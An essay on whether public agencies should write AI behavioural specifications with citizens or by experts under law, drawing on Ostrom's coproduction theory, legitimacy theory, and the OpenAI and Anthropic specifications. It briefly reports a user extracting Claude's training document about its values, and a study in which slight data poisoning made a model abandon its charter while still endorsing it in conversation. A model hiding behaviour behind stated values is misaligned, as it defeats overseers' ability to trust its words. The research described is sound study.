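# Citizen coproduction of behavioural specifications for public-sector AI

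## Behavioural specifications, coproduction and legitimacy explained

A behavioural specification is a written statement of how an AI system should act. People use it to instruct, train or grade the system. Public agencies are putting AI systems into benefits offices, health services, policing and advice lines, and someone has to write down what those systems should tell people and which matters they should not address. The best-known specifications are two company documents, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both cover general-purpose models, so an agency that builds a service on such a model has to add its own rules.

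An expert-drafted specification is one that developers, officials or professionals write, with or without comments from the public. The main alternative is coproduction, a term from the study of public services for work in which professionals and citizens both contribute to planning, designing, delivering or assessing a service. Its advocates expect rules written with the affected community, meaning the people about whom or for whom the system acts, to have a better claim to legitimacy and to be closer to what the public values. Whether either expectation holds depends a good deal on what these terms mean.

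### What a specification contains

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the parts of a behavioural specification. The Model Spec opens with general goals, which explain why the rules exist and help to settle unclear cases. Hard rules are limits that neither users nor the organisations building on the model can override. Defaults cover what the model does without other instructions, and users and organisations can change them. Because instructions from different people can conflict, the Model Spec also ranks them by authority. For grey areas, it lists considerations to weigh, such as preferring reversible steps, and gives short examples that pair an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, while the unacceptable one starts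 by asking the user to justify the business ethically.

Such rules are hard to write well. OpenAI observes that "be honest" is a good value but not a decision procedure, because it does not settle what to do when honesty and warmth conflict. The company's working standard is that one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic request that a second reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) similarly requires wording that models and evaluators will interpret in the same way. Professional drafters often fail to meet this standard. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 user queries that force a choice between principles, and found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading.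 Citizens who take up this work can expect the same difficulties.

### An invented example: the benefits-advice assistant

Suppose a city runs an AI assistant for questions about welfare benefits. A claimant types that she has done some cleaning for cash and asks whether it matters. Should the assistant first warn her that the agency may see the conversation, urge her to declare the income, or refer her to an independent adviser? A long answer could do all three, but the order is important because she may stop reading or start typing details after the first sentence.

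An official might draft the rule as follows:

> When a user mentions earnings, link to the declaration form, give the deadline and tell them that claimants must declare all income. Do not advise on whether particular earnings count.

A claimant might write something else:

> When a user mentions earnings, first warn that the agency may be able to read this conversation. Do not ask how much or when. Give the phone number of an adviser who does not work for the agency, then explain how to declare the earnings.

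The official and the claimant both want to keep the woman out of trouble. The official is concerned about the penalty and the overpayment that grows while income goes undeclared, whereas the claimant is concerned that an offhand remark the woman types could become evidence. Each draft also misses something the other author knows. The official's draft doesn't mention who may be reading what the woman types, and the claimant's delays the one step that stops the debt from growing.

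Neither text can determine whether agency staff read the conversations. As OpenAI points out, a specification describes the model, not the entire product. The claimant's opening warning might become unnecessary if the city stopped keeping transcripts, but redrafting could not make it unnecessary.

### How the text reaches a model

The simplest way to apply a specification is through standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the operator places before every conversation for the model to process. The city could use either draft today and replace it tomorrow without retraining the model. The instructions would still rank below the hard rules of the company that made the model, so a rule that neither claimants nor officials wrote could override an instruction they both agreed on.

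A specification can also serve as training material. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The published version is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), more than ten times the length of the model's published system prompt. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the text to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

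Developers can turn rules into training data in several ways. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, in which developers show a model the relevant policy and collect its reasoning and answer. They then remove the policy text, filter the results with a scoring model, and train on what remains, so the trained model learns to reason from the rules without being shown them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification before the usual training on example behaviour. Two models with identical later training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed.

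*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests how far describing a specification to a model shapes its behaviour. The researchers invented a shipping business with a seven-clause charter, trained models on documents about the charter, and then trained them on example decisions. When every example fitted both the charter and plain profit-seeking, one model followed the charter in 90% of the test cases where the two diverged. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. In a separate experiment, the examples illustrated only five of the seven clauses. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter.

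The shipping business is a toy example, and Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may train their models differently. The result still matters for anyone inviting citizens to write rules. If claimants write the rule on cash earnings and a contractor writes the example answers, the contractor may well influence the assistant's behaviour more than the claimants do.

The remaining route is grading, in which someone scores an AI system's answers against stated standards called evaluation criteria. A set of criteria is a rubric. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated the procedure for 16 models from six developers. For each statement in a published specification, one model wrote test prompts, the model under audit answered them, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. The judge models sometimes applied the statements too literally. For example, an OpenAI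 rule on imminent harm told the assistant to offer a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judge models marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR would have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues attributed much of this to the rule's wording.

The official's draft has the same weakness, because its rule forbids advice on whether particular earnings count. A literal judge would fail an answer that correctly told the claimant about a small sum she may earn without losing benefit. The choice of criterion can also decide between the drafts before anyone runs a test. Every answer that follows the official's rule fails the criterion "the first sentence warns that the agency may read the conversation", and every answer that follows the claimant's rule fails "the first sentence tells the claimant to declare".

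### Coproduction

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues coined the term "coproduction" in the 1970s, when reformers in the United States wanted to merge city services into large professional agencies. They studied policing and found no case in which a big centralised department served neighbourhoods better, more fairly or more cheaply than smaller departments served similar ones. One reason was that police can do little about crime if residents do not report it, much as teachers achieve little with pupils who make no effort. *Crossing the Great Divide* (Ostrom, 1996) defines coproduction as a process in which people who are not in the same organisation contribute the inputs to a good or service. Ostrom disliked the word "client" because it suggests someone who is merely acted upon.

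Coproduction is not always worthwhile, and Ostrom explains when it is. Let G be the effort of officials, C the effort of citizens and Q the resulting service. If the two kinds of effort are pure substitutes, then Q = aG + bC, and the cheapest plan normally uses only one of them. In her example of rubbish collection, either a truck comes round or residents carry their bags to a depot, and the choice depends on cost. If the inputs are complements, each side has something the other needs, and the best plan combines them.

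Much of the dispute over specifications is about which case applies. Officials know benefits law and the limits of the software, while claimants know what people leave out when they talk to the agency, and why. If a good researcher could collect the claimants' knowledge in a few interviews and pass it to the drafters, having claimants help write the specification would add little to the quality of the text, though it might still matter for legitimacy.

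Ostrom's main success story comes from Brazil, where residents of poor neighbourhoods helped plan low-cost sewers. They chose the layout, which affected what they would pay, and signed a petition committing themselves before construction began. Project staff called off any block meeting attended by fewer than half of the households. Planners found they could not restrict the discussion to issues they had chosen. Ostrom stresses that residents were making "real decisions", but also reports that some of the systems performed poorly.

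Later scholars extended the idea well beyond delivery. *Varieties of Participation in Public Services*, by Nabatchi, Sancino and Sicilia, defines coproduction as state actors and lay actors working together to produce benefits in any phase of the service cycle. Lay actors must take part voluntarily, so jury duty does not count. The table lists the four phases, with the invented assistant in the last column.

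| Phase | What it produces | Example from public services | For the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-commissioning | A list of priorities or needs | Residents and police choose target areas for patrols | Deciding whether the city wants an assistant, and for which questions |
| Co-design | A plan or arrangement | Officials and lay people reshape a benefits application | Writing the specification |
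| Co-delivery | A good or service | Parents help to run school activities | Claimants helping other claimants to use the assistant |
| Co-assessment | A monitoring protocol or evaluation | Tenants inspect social housing | Writing the tests and scoring the answers |

The last row is a slightly loose fit because Nabatchi and colleagues treat co-assessment as mostly retrospective, whereas a sensible agency tests an assistant both before and after launch. Test writing still belongs under co-assessment because it produces an evaluation.

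Coproduction can also be divided into levels by who takes part. At the individual level, one person may work one-to-one with a professional. At the group level, participants share a characteristic, such as using the same service. At the collective level, they are diverse members of the whole community. Benefit claimants drafting the rule on cash earnings would be a group, and a cross-section of city residents would be a collective. The level matters because residents who pay for benefits and claimants who live on them may want different rules.

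Researchers have used the word "coproduction" loosely for decades. *A Comprehensive Framework for the Activation, Management, and Evaluation of Co-production*, a review of 266 articles, reports only "some agreement" on a definition like the one above. There is also more evidence on citizens carrying out services than on citizens designing them. Voorberg, Bekkers and Tummers reviewed 122 studies in *A systematic review of co-creation and co-production* and counted 68 instances of citizens carrying out part of a service, such as separating their rubbish, and 37 of citizens helping to design one, which is much closer to writing a specification.

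In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply coproduction to AI, proposing joint work at every stage from framing the problem to maintaining the system. They note that most participatory AI projects involve people only briefly or in a single phase, and leave experts to define the problem and oversee the system after launch. Their own proposal came from workshops with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, which suggests that reliance on experts is hard to avoid.

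### Consultation and randomly chosen panels

Consultation means asking people for views that the organiser may use or ignore. The city might publish the official's draft, collect comments for six weeks and then change little or nothing. In coproduction, the claimants would work on the text itself alongside the officials. Voorberg and colleagues similarly reserve "co-creation" for active involvement, because "participation" can be passive.

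For a randomly chosen panel, organisers draw members by lottery from the general public, give them information and time to argue, and ask for a joint recommendation. Such a panel can resemble the city's population quite well and still contain hardly anyone who has claimed benefits. It may also stop at broad principles and leave the drafting to staff. If its members write rules or tests with officials, the panel becomes a form of collective coproduction.

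Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, sorts participation by purpose into knowledge transfer, collective decision-making, choice and voice, and arbitration and oversight. Consultation fits most easily under knowledge transfer. Coproduction can fall under either knowledge transfer or collective decision-making, depending on whether the claimants share in the final choice. Claimants could spend months helping to draft a specification and still lack binding power, meaning a participant body's legal ability to stop or change a decision.

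All of these formats are open to participation bias, a systematic difference between the people who take part and the people whose interests are at stake. They are also open to capture, in which a group with its own interest gains control of the process or its result.

### Legitimacy and three tests of it

Legitimacy is an authority's right to set rules for people. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the authority has that right, and surveys can measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense of legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate if its participants have a certain faith in it. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if its power is justified. David Beetham's view is somewhere between the two. He considers a power relationship legitimate when one can justify it in terms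 of people's beliefs, which is a stronger condition than people believing it is legitimate.

Legitimacy is also distinct from getting the answer right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit holds that a state may impose a just order in an inappropriate way and so lack legitimacy, and that a legitimate state may fail to impose a just order. A rule about cash earnings could likewise be right without being legitimate, or the reverse.

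The political scientist Schmidt offers a more practical set of tests in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. Input legitimacy concerns participation by the people, and output legitimacy concerns whether policies work for them. Fritz Scharpf drew both ideas from systems theory. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process between input and output, which she judges by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) uses plainer labels: political for input, procedural for throughput and performance for output.

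Schmidt was writing about the European Union, and her scheme needs some adjustment for a single rulebook. In her scheme, input runs largely through elections and pressure on representatives, and consultation with organised groups counts as throughput. No one elects the people who write a chatbot's instructions, so input legitimacy for the benefits assistant is better judged by whether claimants had a say in the rule. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the procedure was fair and open, for example whether officials gave reasons when they struck out a claimant's sentence. Output legitimacy depends on what happens to claimants afterwards, including whether they receive the right payments and avoid penalties.

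Schmidt argues that good results can sometimes make up for thin participation, and participation for mediocre results. A good procedure cannot make up for weakness in either, but a corrupt or biased one casts doubt on both. If a manager quietly deleted the warning about transcripts after the last drafting session, the claimants would still have had their say and the shortened rule might even work well. But once the deletion came out, few of them would be likely to give the city credit for either. Schmidt bases this argument on the history of European institutions, so it is only a plausible hypothesis for a city benefits office.

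Perceived legitimacy can diverge from the results of all three tests. If the agency read every conversation and the assistant never mentioned it, a survey might well find claimants content with the rules until they learned that the agency was reading. Conversely, claimants with long experience of benefit sanctions might distrust a rule even if they had helped to write it.

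## The case for writing specifications with the people affected

The main arguments for coproducing specifications are that claimants know things officials do not, that people subject to a public authority should share in making its rules, and that rules made this way work better in practice. These arguments support involving different people. Claimants' knowledge is a reason to involve claimants, but a right to share in government belongs to every citizen, including those who will never claim a benefit.

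### The argument from knowledge

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) quotes Birhane and colleagues, who hold that AI meant to serve justice and prosperity needs the "knowledge, expertise and interests" of people other than its designers. The theory behind this view is older and comes from the study of services. Whitaker, in *Coproduction*, observed that a producer of goods turns raw materials into something it can then deliver, and that services meant to change people, such as education and health care, do not work like this. Parks, Baker and colleagues (1980), in *Consumers as Coproducers of Public Services*, expressed the point as a formula:

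Q = kGᵈCᵉ

Here Q is the output of the service, G the effort of officials, C the effort of citizens, and k, d and e are positive constants. If C is zero, Q is zero however hard the officials work. An extra hour of official effort also achieves more when citizens contribute more. Parks and colleagues thought that in most real services officials could produce something on their own, but doubted that it would be much. Fire protection, for instance, depends more on households' precautions than on the fire service. Ostrom, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote that producing a service is "difficult without the active participation of those supposedly receiving the service".

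Although a specification is a text, the advice it shapes is a service that needs claimants' cooperation. The benefits assistant can help the woman who cleaned for cash only if she types what happened, and whether she does depends partly on how the assistant opens the conversation. Other claimants are probably better than officials at predicting what wording would make her close the chat.

Advocates argue that interviewing the people affected can miss problems, because interviewers ask about the ones they have already thought of. In the Brazilian sewer projects, for example, the issues that residents raised differed from city to city. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which researchers used comics and similar prompts to discuss planned AI systems with community members. Participants questioned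 whether the technical problem was the right one to solve, and pointed to structural problems that the developers could not see.

This is good evidence for asking people early and with an open agenda, but weaker evidence for having them draft the specification, because the researchers learned these things by asking. The sewer project is also inconclusive, because an engineer, José Carlos de Melo, came up with the cheaper design. Conventional designs put large iron pipes deep under the streets, to engineering standards set in the capital. His design ran small pipes through yards and under pavements, at about a quarter of the cost for that part of the network. Ostrom notes that residents had the skills to dig and maintain the lines, so the project combined their knowledge with the engineer's.

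A harder problem is that knowing one's own case does not yield a rule for all cases. A claimant who lost money after mentioning a cleaning job knows how the agency failed her. She may not know how many others would be scared by a warning about transcripts and never declare their earnings. People with similar knowledge can also disagree. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports two studies, with 12 and 28 participants, in which Montréal residents judged images of streets. They agreed more on some visible features than on social qualities such as inclusivity. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not end the disagreement. The samples are small, and judging streets is different from writing benefits rules, but claimants seem unlikely to agree more about sanctions than residents did about streets.

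One answer, from Ostrom, is to have a large authority write general rules and let smaller units adapt them. For example, a national body might set the number of school days while each district chooses dates that fit the local harvest. Similarly, a city could require the assistant to disclose who can read a conversation and let groups of claimants decide how to word the disclosure. This works only where local variation is possible. If every user gets the same assistant, someone still has to decide whether its first sentence is about transcripts or the duty to declare.

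Mushkani proposes that cities keep a register of the values people express and a log of their disagreements, instead of averaging them into one score. Drafters could see from the log what they are overriding, but they would still have to make the choice. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's proposal makes better use of personal experience. People would bring individual cases to a court, which would build general principles from its decisions, much as judges do in common-law systems. A claimant would only need to know her own case well. But the judges would do the generalising, so this is no longer an argument for claimants writing the rules.

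### The argument from authority

Many advocates would object to officials writing the rules alone even if officials already knew everything that claimants know. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, complains that a few private AI companies are setting the rules of a new system, and that the people inside it have "no exit and no voice". The complaint also applies with some force to a benefits office, because claimants cannot get their benefits from another provider.

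Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, develops the argument most fully. AI systems increasingly exercise power over people, in government and through private platforms. Power is stable only if people widely believe that its holders have a right to it. A published constitution such as Anthropic's helps somewhat, because people can read and debate its principles, but the company still chose them. In a democracy, Abiri argues, law has authority because citizens regard themselves as its authors. The public should therefore write the constitution for AI, and the law should require developers to use it.

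Abiri's scheme covers private as well as government systems. Every model above a certain size or capability would have to train on the public constitution of the jurisdiction where it operates. The state could enforce this with fines, or by shielding compliant developers from liability. An AI Court would hear complaints and keep a public collection of precedents. If it found that a lending system had turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants, developers could use the ruling to train later models. Abiri calls the scheme a thought experiment. It assumes that AI will transform power relationships and that training on a constitution works as the method's developers claim. He leaves open whether American free-speech law would allow it, and how small countries could enforce their constitutions against global companies.

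Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, so he is predicting what people will accept, and he could be wrong. If claimants trusted a rulebook written by senior judges more than one written by their neighbours, his argument would favour the judges. That finding would not change the mind of someone who thinks people have a right to help make the rules.

In its 2026 memorandum *Participatory AI development model*, the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra notes that Finland's constitution gives citizens the possibility to influence decisions that concern them, and argues that "this right should also extend to the development and deployment of AI". That extension is easy to accept where an AI system affects who gets a benefit, but it is less clear how much influence the right requires. An agency could publish a draft, read the comments, change one sentence and say that citizens had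 influenced the decision.

Mushkani and colleagues go much further and propose giving communities a veto. Their proposal came out of workshops whose participants wanted decision-making power to move "closer to the communities who will live with the outcomes". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) bases the public's role on the stakes. Public authorship is warranted where a system meaningfully affects speech, access to opportunities, or legal and administrative outcomes. For other systems, publishing and registering the rules may be enough. The benefits assistant would probably qualify for public authorship, since a claimant who follows bad advice may face a penalty.

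Abiri would put the rules for government systems into statutes or agency regulations, which legislators and officials normally draft. He would add representative panels of citizens and require the adopting institution to consider their proposals and either adopt them or justify departing from them. He warns that without such conditions, people will regard the exercise as ceremonial. This requirement to justify is much stronger than ordinary consultation but weaker than a veto, because an agency with a plausible reason can still refuse.

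The argument also leaves open whose say should count. Abiri wants the political community of a whole jurisdiction to write the specification, while Mushkani and colleagues want power to rest with the people who bear the consequences. Suppose most residents want the assistant to stress the duty to declare, and most claimants want it to give the warning about transcripts first. Both groups can appeal to a right to share in the decision, residents because they pay for the benefits and claimants because they live with the penalties. The city therefore needs some other basis for choosing between them.

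No process for writing rules will include everyone they affect. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which discusses a possible global constitution for AI, concedes that a document based on unrepresentative input would have limited legitimacy, but adds that every constitutional tradition now accepted as legitimate began with an exclusion at least as serious. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect representation before starting. But many of those traditions had to admit the excluded groups later, so the comparison at best supports adopting rules that those left out can reopen.

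### The argument from results

Some advocates care less about rights than about whether the rules work. They expect coproduced rules to fit local conditions better because the people who wrote them know those conditions. They also expect people to follow rules more willingly when they have agreed to them. Econlib's *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules* applies the idea of coproduction to rule-making. It explains that Elinor and Vincent Ostrom saw self-governance as a way to identify when governments are likely to solve problems and when they make them worse.

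The best-known evidence concerns shared natural resources. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that large studies of Nepalese irrigation and of forests in many places cast doubt on the assumption that governments always protect shared resources better than the people who use them. In experiments, letting participants talk to each other reduced overharvesting, contrary to game theory's predictions. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* includes the principles that most people affected by the rules belong to the group that can modify them, and that monitors are users themselves or answer to users.

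These findings justify less than advocates sometimes want. Governments may still do better quite often, even if they do not always do so. The design principles come from institutions that lasted, and one would need to know how many failed institutions had the same features. In Ostrom's fieldwork in four Nigerian villages, far more pupils attended, finished primary school and passed external examinations where parents supported the school. But she compared levels of support, not who wrote the school's rules, and villages with keen parents may differ in other ways.

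Farmers who agree on an irrigation schedule are making rules for themselves, and they can see when a neighbour cheats. A specification for an AI assistant instructs a model, which will not comply better because claimants or staff helped to write it. Any such effect would have to come from changes in how people behave. Claimants who trusted the rules might use the assistant more and declare their earnings sooner, and staff who helped to write them might stop working around the system. This is plausible, but most claimants would have to trust rules that only a few of them had helped to write.

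Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that self-interest is only part of why people obey rules, and that they also obey when they think an authority and its methods are proper. Tyler's work suggests that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains itself, listens and treats them with respect. An agency could do all of that with a specification written by its lawyers. To show that coproduction adds something, researchers would have to compare it with expert drafting by an agency that treats people courteously and explains the specification well. Trials of user involvement in public services come closer to such a test than studies of forests do.

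### Three versions of coproduction

Advocates also differ on how much of the text citizens should write. In the most demanding version, citizens write the rules themselves. Among recent projects, Sitra's comes closest to this, since citizens wrote most of the statements in a national online dialogue. The project then turned the statements into a technical rulebook for a language model, and whoever does that decides what a statement means in cases its author never considered.

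In a second version, citizens set the aims and experts write the rules. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that roughly followed this approach. In two workshops, 14 members of the public, including priests, journalists and retirees, built imaginary AI agents out of Lego, Play-Doh and office supplies and told stories about the agents' effects. In a third workshop, 43 officials, industry experts and others judged whether the ideas were feasible. Because each workshop had new participants, the people who built the agents did not hear the experts discuss them.

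This division of labour means citizens don't have to do the technical drafting, but it can leave the decisive choices to the experts. If claimants set the aim "keep people out of trouble", both the official's draft on cash earnings and the claimant's satisfy it. The drafts differ in what the woman sees first, and the aim is too general to settle that.

In the remaining version, experts draft the specification and citizens revise or reject it. The veto that Mushkani and colleagues propose would allow rejection. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a related scheme in which a council would select three AI constitutions but draft none. The candidates would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures, and the chosen texts would stay in force for two years. Whether this gives citizens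 control depends on who sits on the council. Reviewing a draft is easier than writing one. But voting on a whole document is a clumsy way to fix one bad rule, so claimants may find the power to revise more useful than the power to reject.

Abiri proposes what constitutional scholars call an hourglass process, in which citizens contribute aims at the start and review the draft at the end. He concedes that people currently know too little about AI to take part effectively, so the state would first educate them. Hearings and online consultations would then collect their ideas and concerns. A small group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives would draft the text, shielded from excessive public scrutiny so that they could bargain candidly. The draft would then return to the public for debate, refinement and ratification, perhaps by referendum. Albert and Frazier, writing about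 national constitutions, also see a series of steps that require different degrees of public participation. A referendum would be excessive for a city benefits office, but claimants could review the draft line by line and see the reasons for any change they had not asked for.

### What recent projects aim at

The stated aims of recent public-sector projects are often more modest than these arguments. Sitra wanted to address low trust in AI, increase public understanding, give citizens agency, and produce a rulebook for public services and a method others in Europe could use. Saxena and colleagues hope participation will promote transparency, build trust, and reveal biases and harms before a system goes live. Mushkani has a more ambitious aim, a civic "Right to AI" that would include power over decisions and a way to contest them.

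The University of Birmingham's *AI in government isn’t failing. We’re building it wrong* announces a project on coproducing government AI that will study efficiency, compliance and trust. Its definition of coproduction covers agencies, frontline administrators, business users, digital teams and technology providers. It omits citizens, although the announcement describes trust, fairness and legitimacy as their concerns. Frontline staff know a lot about how systems fail, so such a project could well improve the software, but neither the argument from authority nor the argument from claimants' own knowledge would support a project without citizens.

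Trust is an awkward aim for coproduction, since a well-run workshop might raise it without changing any rules. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI, and warn of "pseudo-participation". They suggest measuring how far public input changes the final design, and cite Boston, where the measure was documented changes to project plans. They also want agencies to write participation into contracts with AI vendors, because most agencies buy their systems instead of building them. Amsterdam's procurement strategy already requires vendors to show how they will engage citizens, though the city is still working out how to judge whether they have done so.

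## The case for expert drafting under law

Supporters of expert drafting can accept that claimants know things officials don't. They think elected bodies should decide what an agency is for, officials and specialists should write the specification within those limits, and courts, auditors and legislators should correct their mistakes. A sensible drafter would interview claimants and publish a draft for comment, but keep the final say. The best-documented examples of expert drafting come from OpenAI and Anthropic. No legislature told either company what to write, so their documents, though a good guide to professional drafting, are a poor guide to drafting under law.

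### How OpenAI writes the Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec or comment on one. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group from different departments approves the final text. The company describes much of the drafting as translating existing work on safety and behaviour into simpler, more consistent text. The writers usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do, so some rules are targets.

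Revisions happen when users report confusing answers, staff find ambiguities in testing, safety policies change, or new products need their own rules. OpenAI has also asked about 1,000 people to comment on model behaviour and draft rules, although it conceded in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that these pilot studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

The Model Spec ranks instructions from developers, the organisations that build on OpenAI's models, below its hard rules but above instructions from users. Users can still override many defaults. For example, if a user asks the model to make fun of him, it should generally do so despite the default policy against abuse. The model's tone can shift with the context, but a user who wants it to depart from the facts has to say so explicitly.

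A city that built the benefits assistant on such a model would be a developer. If its official forbade the assistant to advise on whether particular earnings count, the woman who cleaned for cash should not be able to get that advice by asking for it.

### How Anthropic wrote its constitution

Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and Joe Carlsmith was the other lead author. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues also credit three more people by name, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Willison counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements. Two are Catholic clergy, one a pastor with a master's degree in computer science and the other a bishop with a background in moral theology.

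Anthropic expects to keep revising Claude's constitution. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks the company to promise to at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them. That promise would still give the public no part in the revisions.

Abiri notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic's constitution explains both how Claude should behave and why. Azar reports a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, although some absolute bans remain, such as the one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic wrote the text mainly for Claude and preferred precision to accessibility, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. A public agency would do better to write mainly for people, as OpenAI did, because claimants, councillors and judges can't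 check a text they struggle to read.

Abiri also points to a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. The passage is unlikely to matter in a benefits office, but it means that company staff have set conditions on when a model should obey a government.

### A case from Dutch local government

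Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, discuss the algorithms that governments use to check compliance with social security rules or to predict crime. Citing research on Dutch municipalities by Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn, they report that civil servants often develop such systems within their own authority, without a policy choice by the government.

Although these systems are not chatbots, a chatbot's instructions seem, if anything, less likely to reach an elected council, because they look like a matter of wording. Experts working under law can therefore draft them without any elected person reading them.

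### The argument from statute

A benefits agency has only the powers that legislation gives it. The legislature creates a benefit, decides who qualifies and orders the agency to pay it. Citizens have therefore already authorised the agency's aims, through elections in which claimants and other residents vote on equal terms. An unelected drafting panel of perhaps thirty people cannot suspend anyone's entitlements or set aside equality law. If the panel wanted an assistant that discouraged claims from ethnic minorities, or one that helped people hide their earnings, the agency would have to refuse.

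On this argument, the legislature can also settle conflicts between the residents who pay for benefits and the claimants who live on them. Both groups elect it, and it can strike a balance between them and change that balance later. Abiri wants citizens to write the rules, and a defender of expert drafting can reply that they already do so indirectly, through the legislators they elect.

Some advocates of participation concede part of this. *Power to the People?* (2022) treats participation as an important tool for developing AI, but not as the best way to settle norms that democratic institutions and laws should decide. The paper mentions the coercive enforcement of law as something that needs a stronger form of legitimacy, and cutting a claimant's benefit is a clear example of such enforcement.

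Critics of Anthropic's constitution have also argued that it should rely more on law. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that the constitution's justifications have shifted from widely recognised outside authorities to the document's own ethical reasoning. The paper calls the result illegitimate, partly because the shift weakens the link between Claude's values and those of its users. Its sketch of a Danish constitution for AI starts from existing traditions and legal frameworks, and treats applicable law as a minimum standard. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, similarly recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, a kind of legal basis that a public agency already has.

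### Skill, scale and accountability

Defenders of expert drafting also argue that the work needs people who can see the whole document. Under the claimant's rule on cash earnings, the assistant must not ask how much the woman earned. If a rule from another workshop required it to work out whether small earnings affect a claim, the assistant could not follow both, and neither workshop would have noticed the conflict. For similar reasons, developers have had physicians write tests for health advice.

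OpenAI makes a related point, that "nobody can fit the full set of behaviors" in their head along with the training process and the consequences, but draws a different lesson: it relies on many contributors and reviewers. That is a good reason for a permanent team with wide review, but it doesn't explain why a claimant could not be one of the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues also found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in company specifications, so professional drafting doesn't guarantee consistency either.

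How drafters organise the text also affects how much overview the work requires. *Living constitutions* criticises the latest version of Anthropic's constitution for tying its values together so closely that anyone adapting it must accept whole groups of them or revise heavily. An agency that wrote more separable rules could hand some of them to claimants with less risk to the rest.

A better argument for experts is that some problems appear only at scale. Suppose a badly worded rule misleads one user in 2,000. Thirty claimants testing the assistant in a workshop would probably never see the problem, but in a city with 200,000 conversations a year it would mislead about 100 people. OpenAI likewise observes that real use contains many edge cases that show up only at scale. Finding them requires searching the records, and agency staff have the access and the time. This is a reason to have experts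 monitor the assistant and propose amendments. It is a weaker reason for them to write the first draft alone, particularly as analysts can learn very little from the record of a claimant who reads the opening sentence and closes the chat.

The remaining argument for expert drafting is that officials can be held accountable. If the assistant gives bad advice, a council can summon the official who approved the rule, and her employer can discipline her. Volunteers who wrote a bad rule face no such consequences. This accountability depends on people knowing who approved what, and in the Dutch case it isn't obvious that councillors would. It also requires only that an official approve the text, so volunteers could write it. Still, an official who has to answer for a rule will reasonably want the power to change it, which limits how far an agency can promise to adopt whatever claimants write.

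### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the best-known general case against wider participation in AI. He opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He argues that AI does not create a need for this kind of legitimation, and that participation would duplicate existing forms of government. It would also use a lot of resources, which itself leads to injustice. He thinks it would be morally short-sighted, and that the public would make oversights of its own. He also considers participation the wrong response to the injustices that motivate its supporters, such as discriminatory hiring software.

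Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, explain the reasoning behind the claim about legitimation. Participation is expensive and slow and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a cooperative system could each help to justify it. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these, because where AI coerces people, as in government or the courts, the institution was already coercing them, and any pervasive effects come from the underlying structures of society.

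On this reasoning, the benefits office needs democratic control because it can stop someone's income. It needed that control just as much when it used paper forms, so buying a chatbot does not create a new reason for a citizens' panel.

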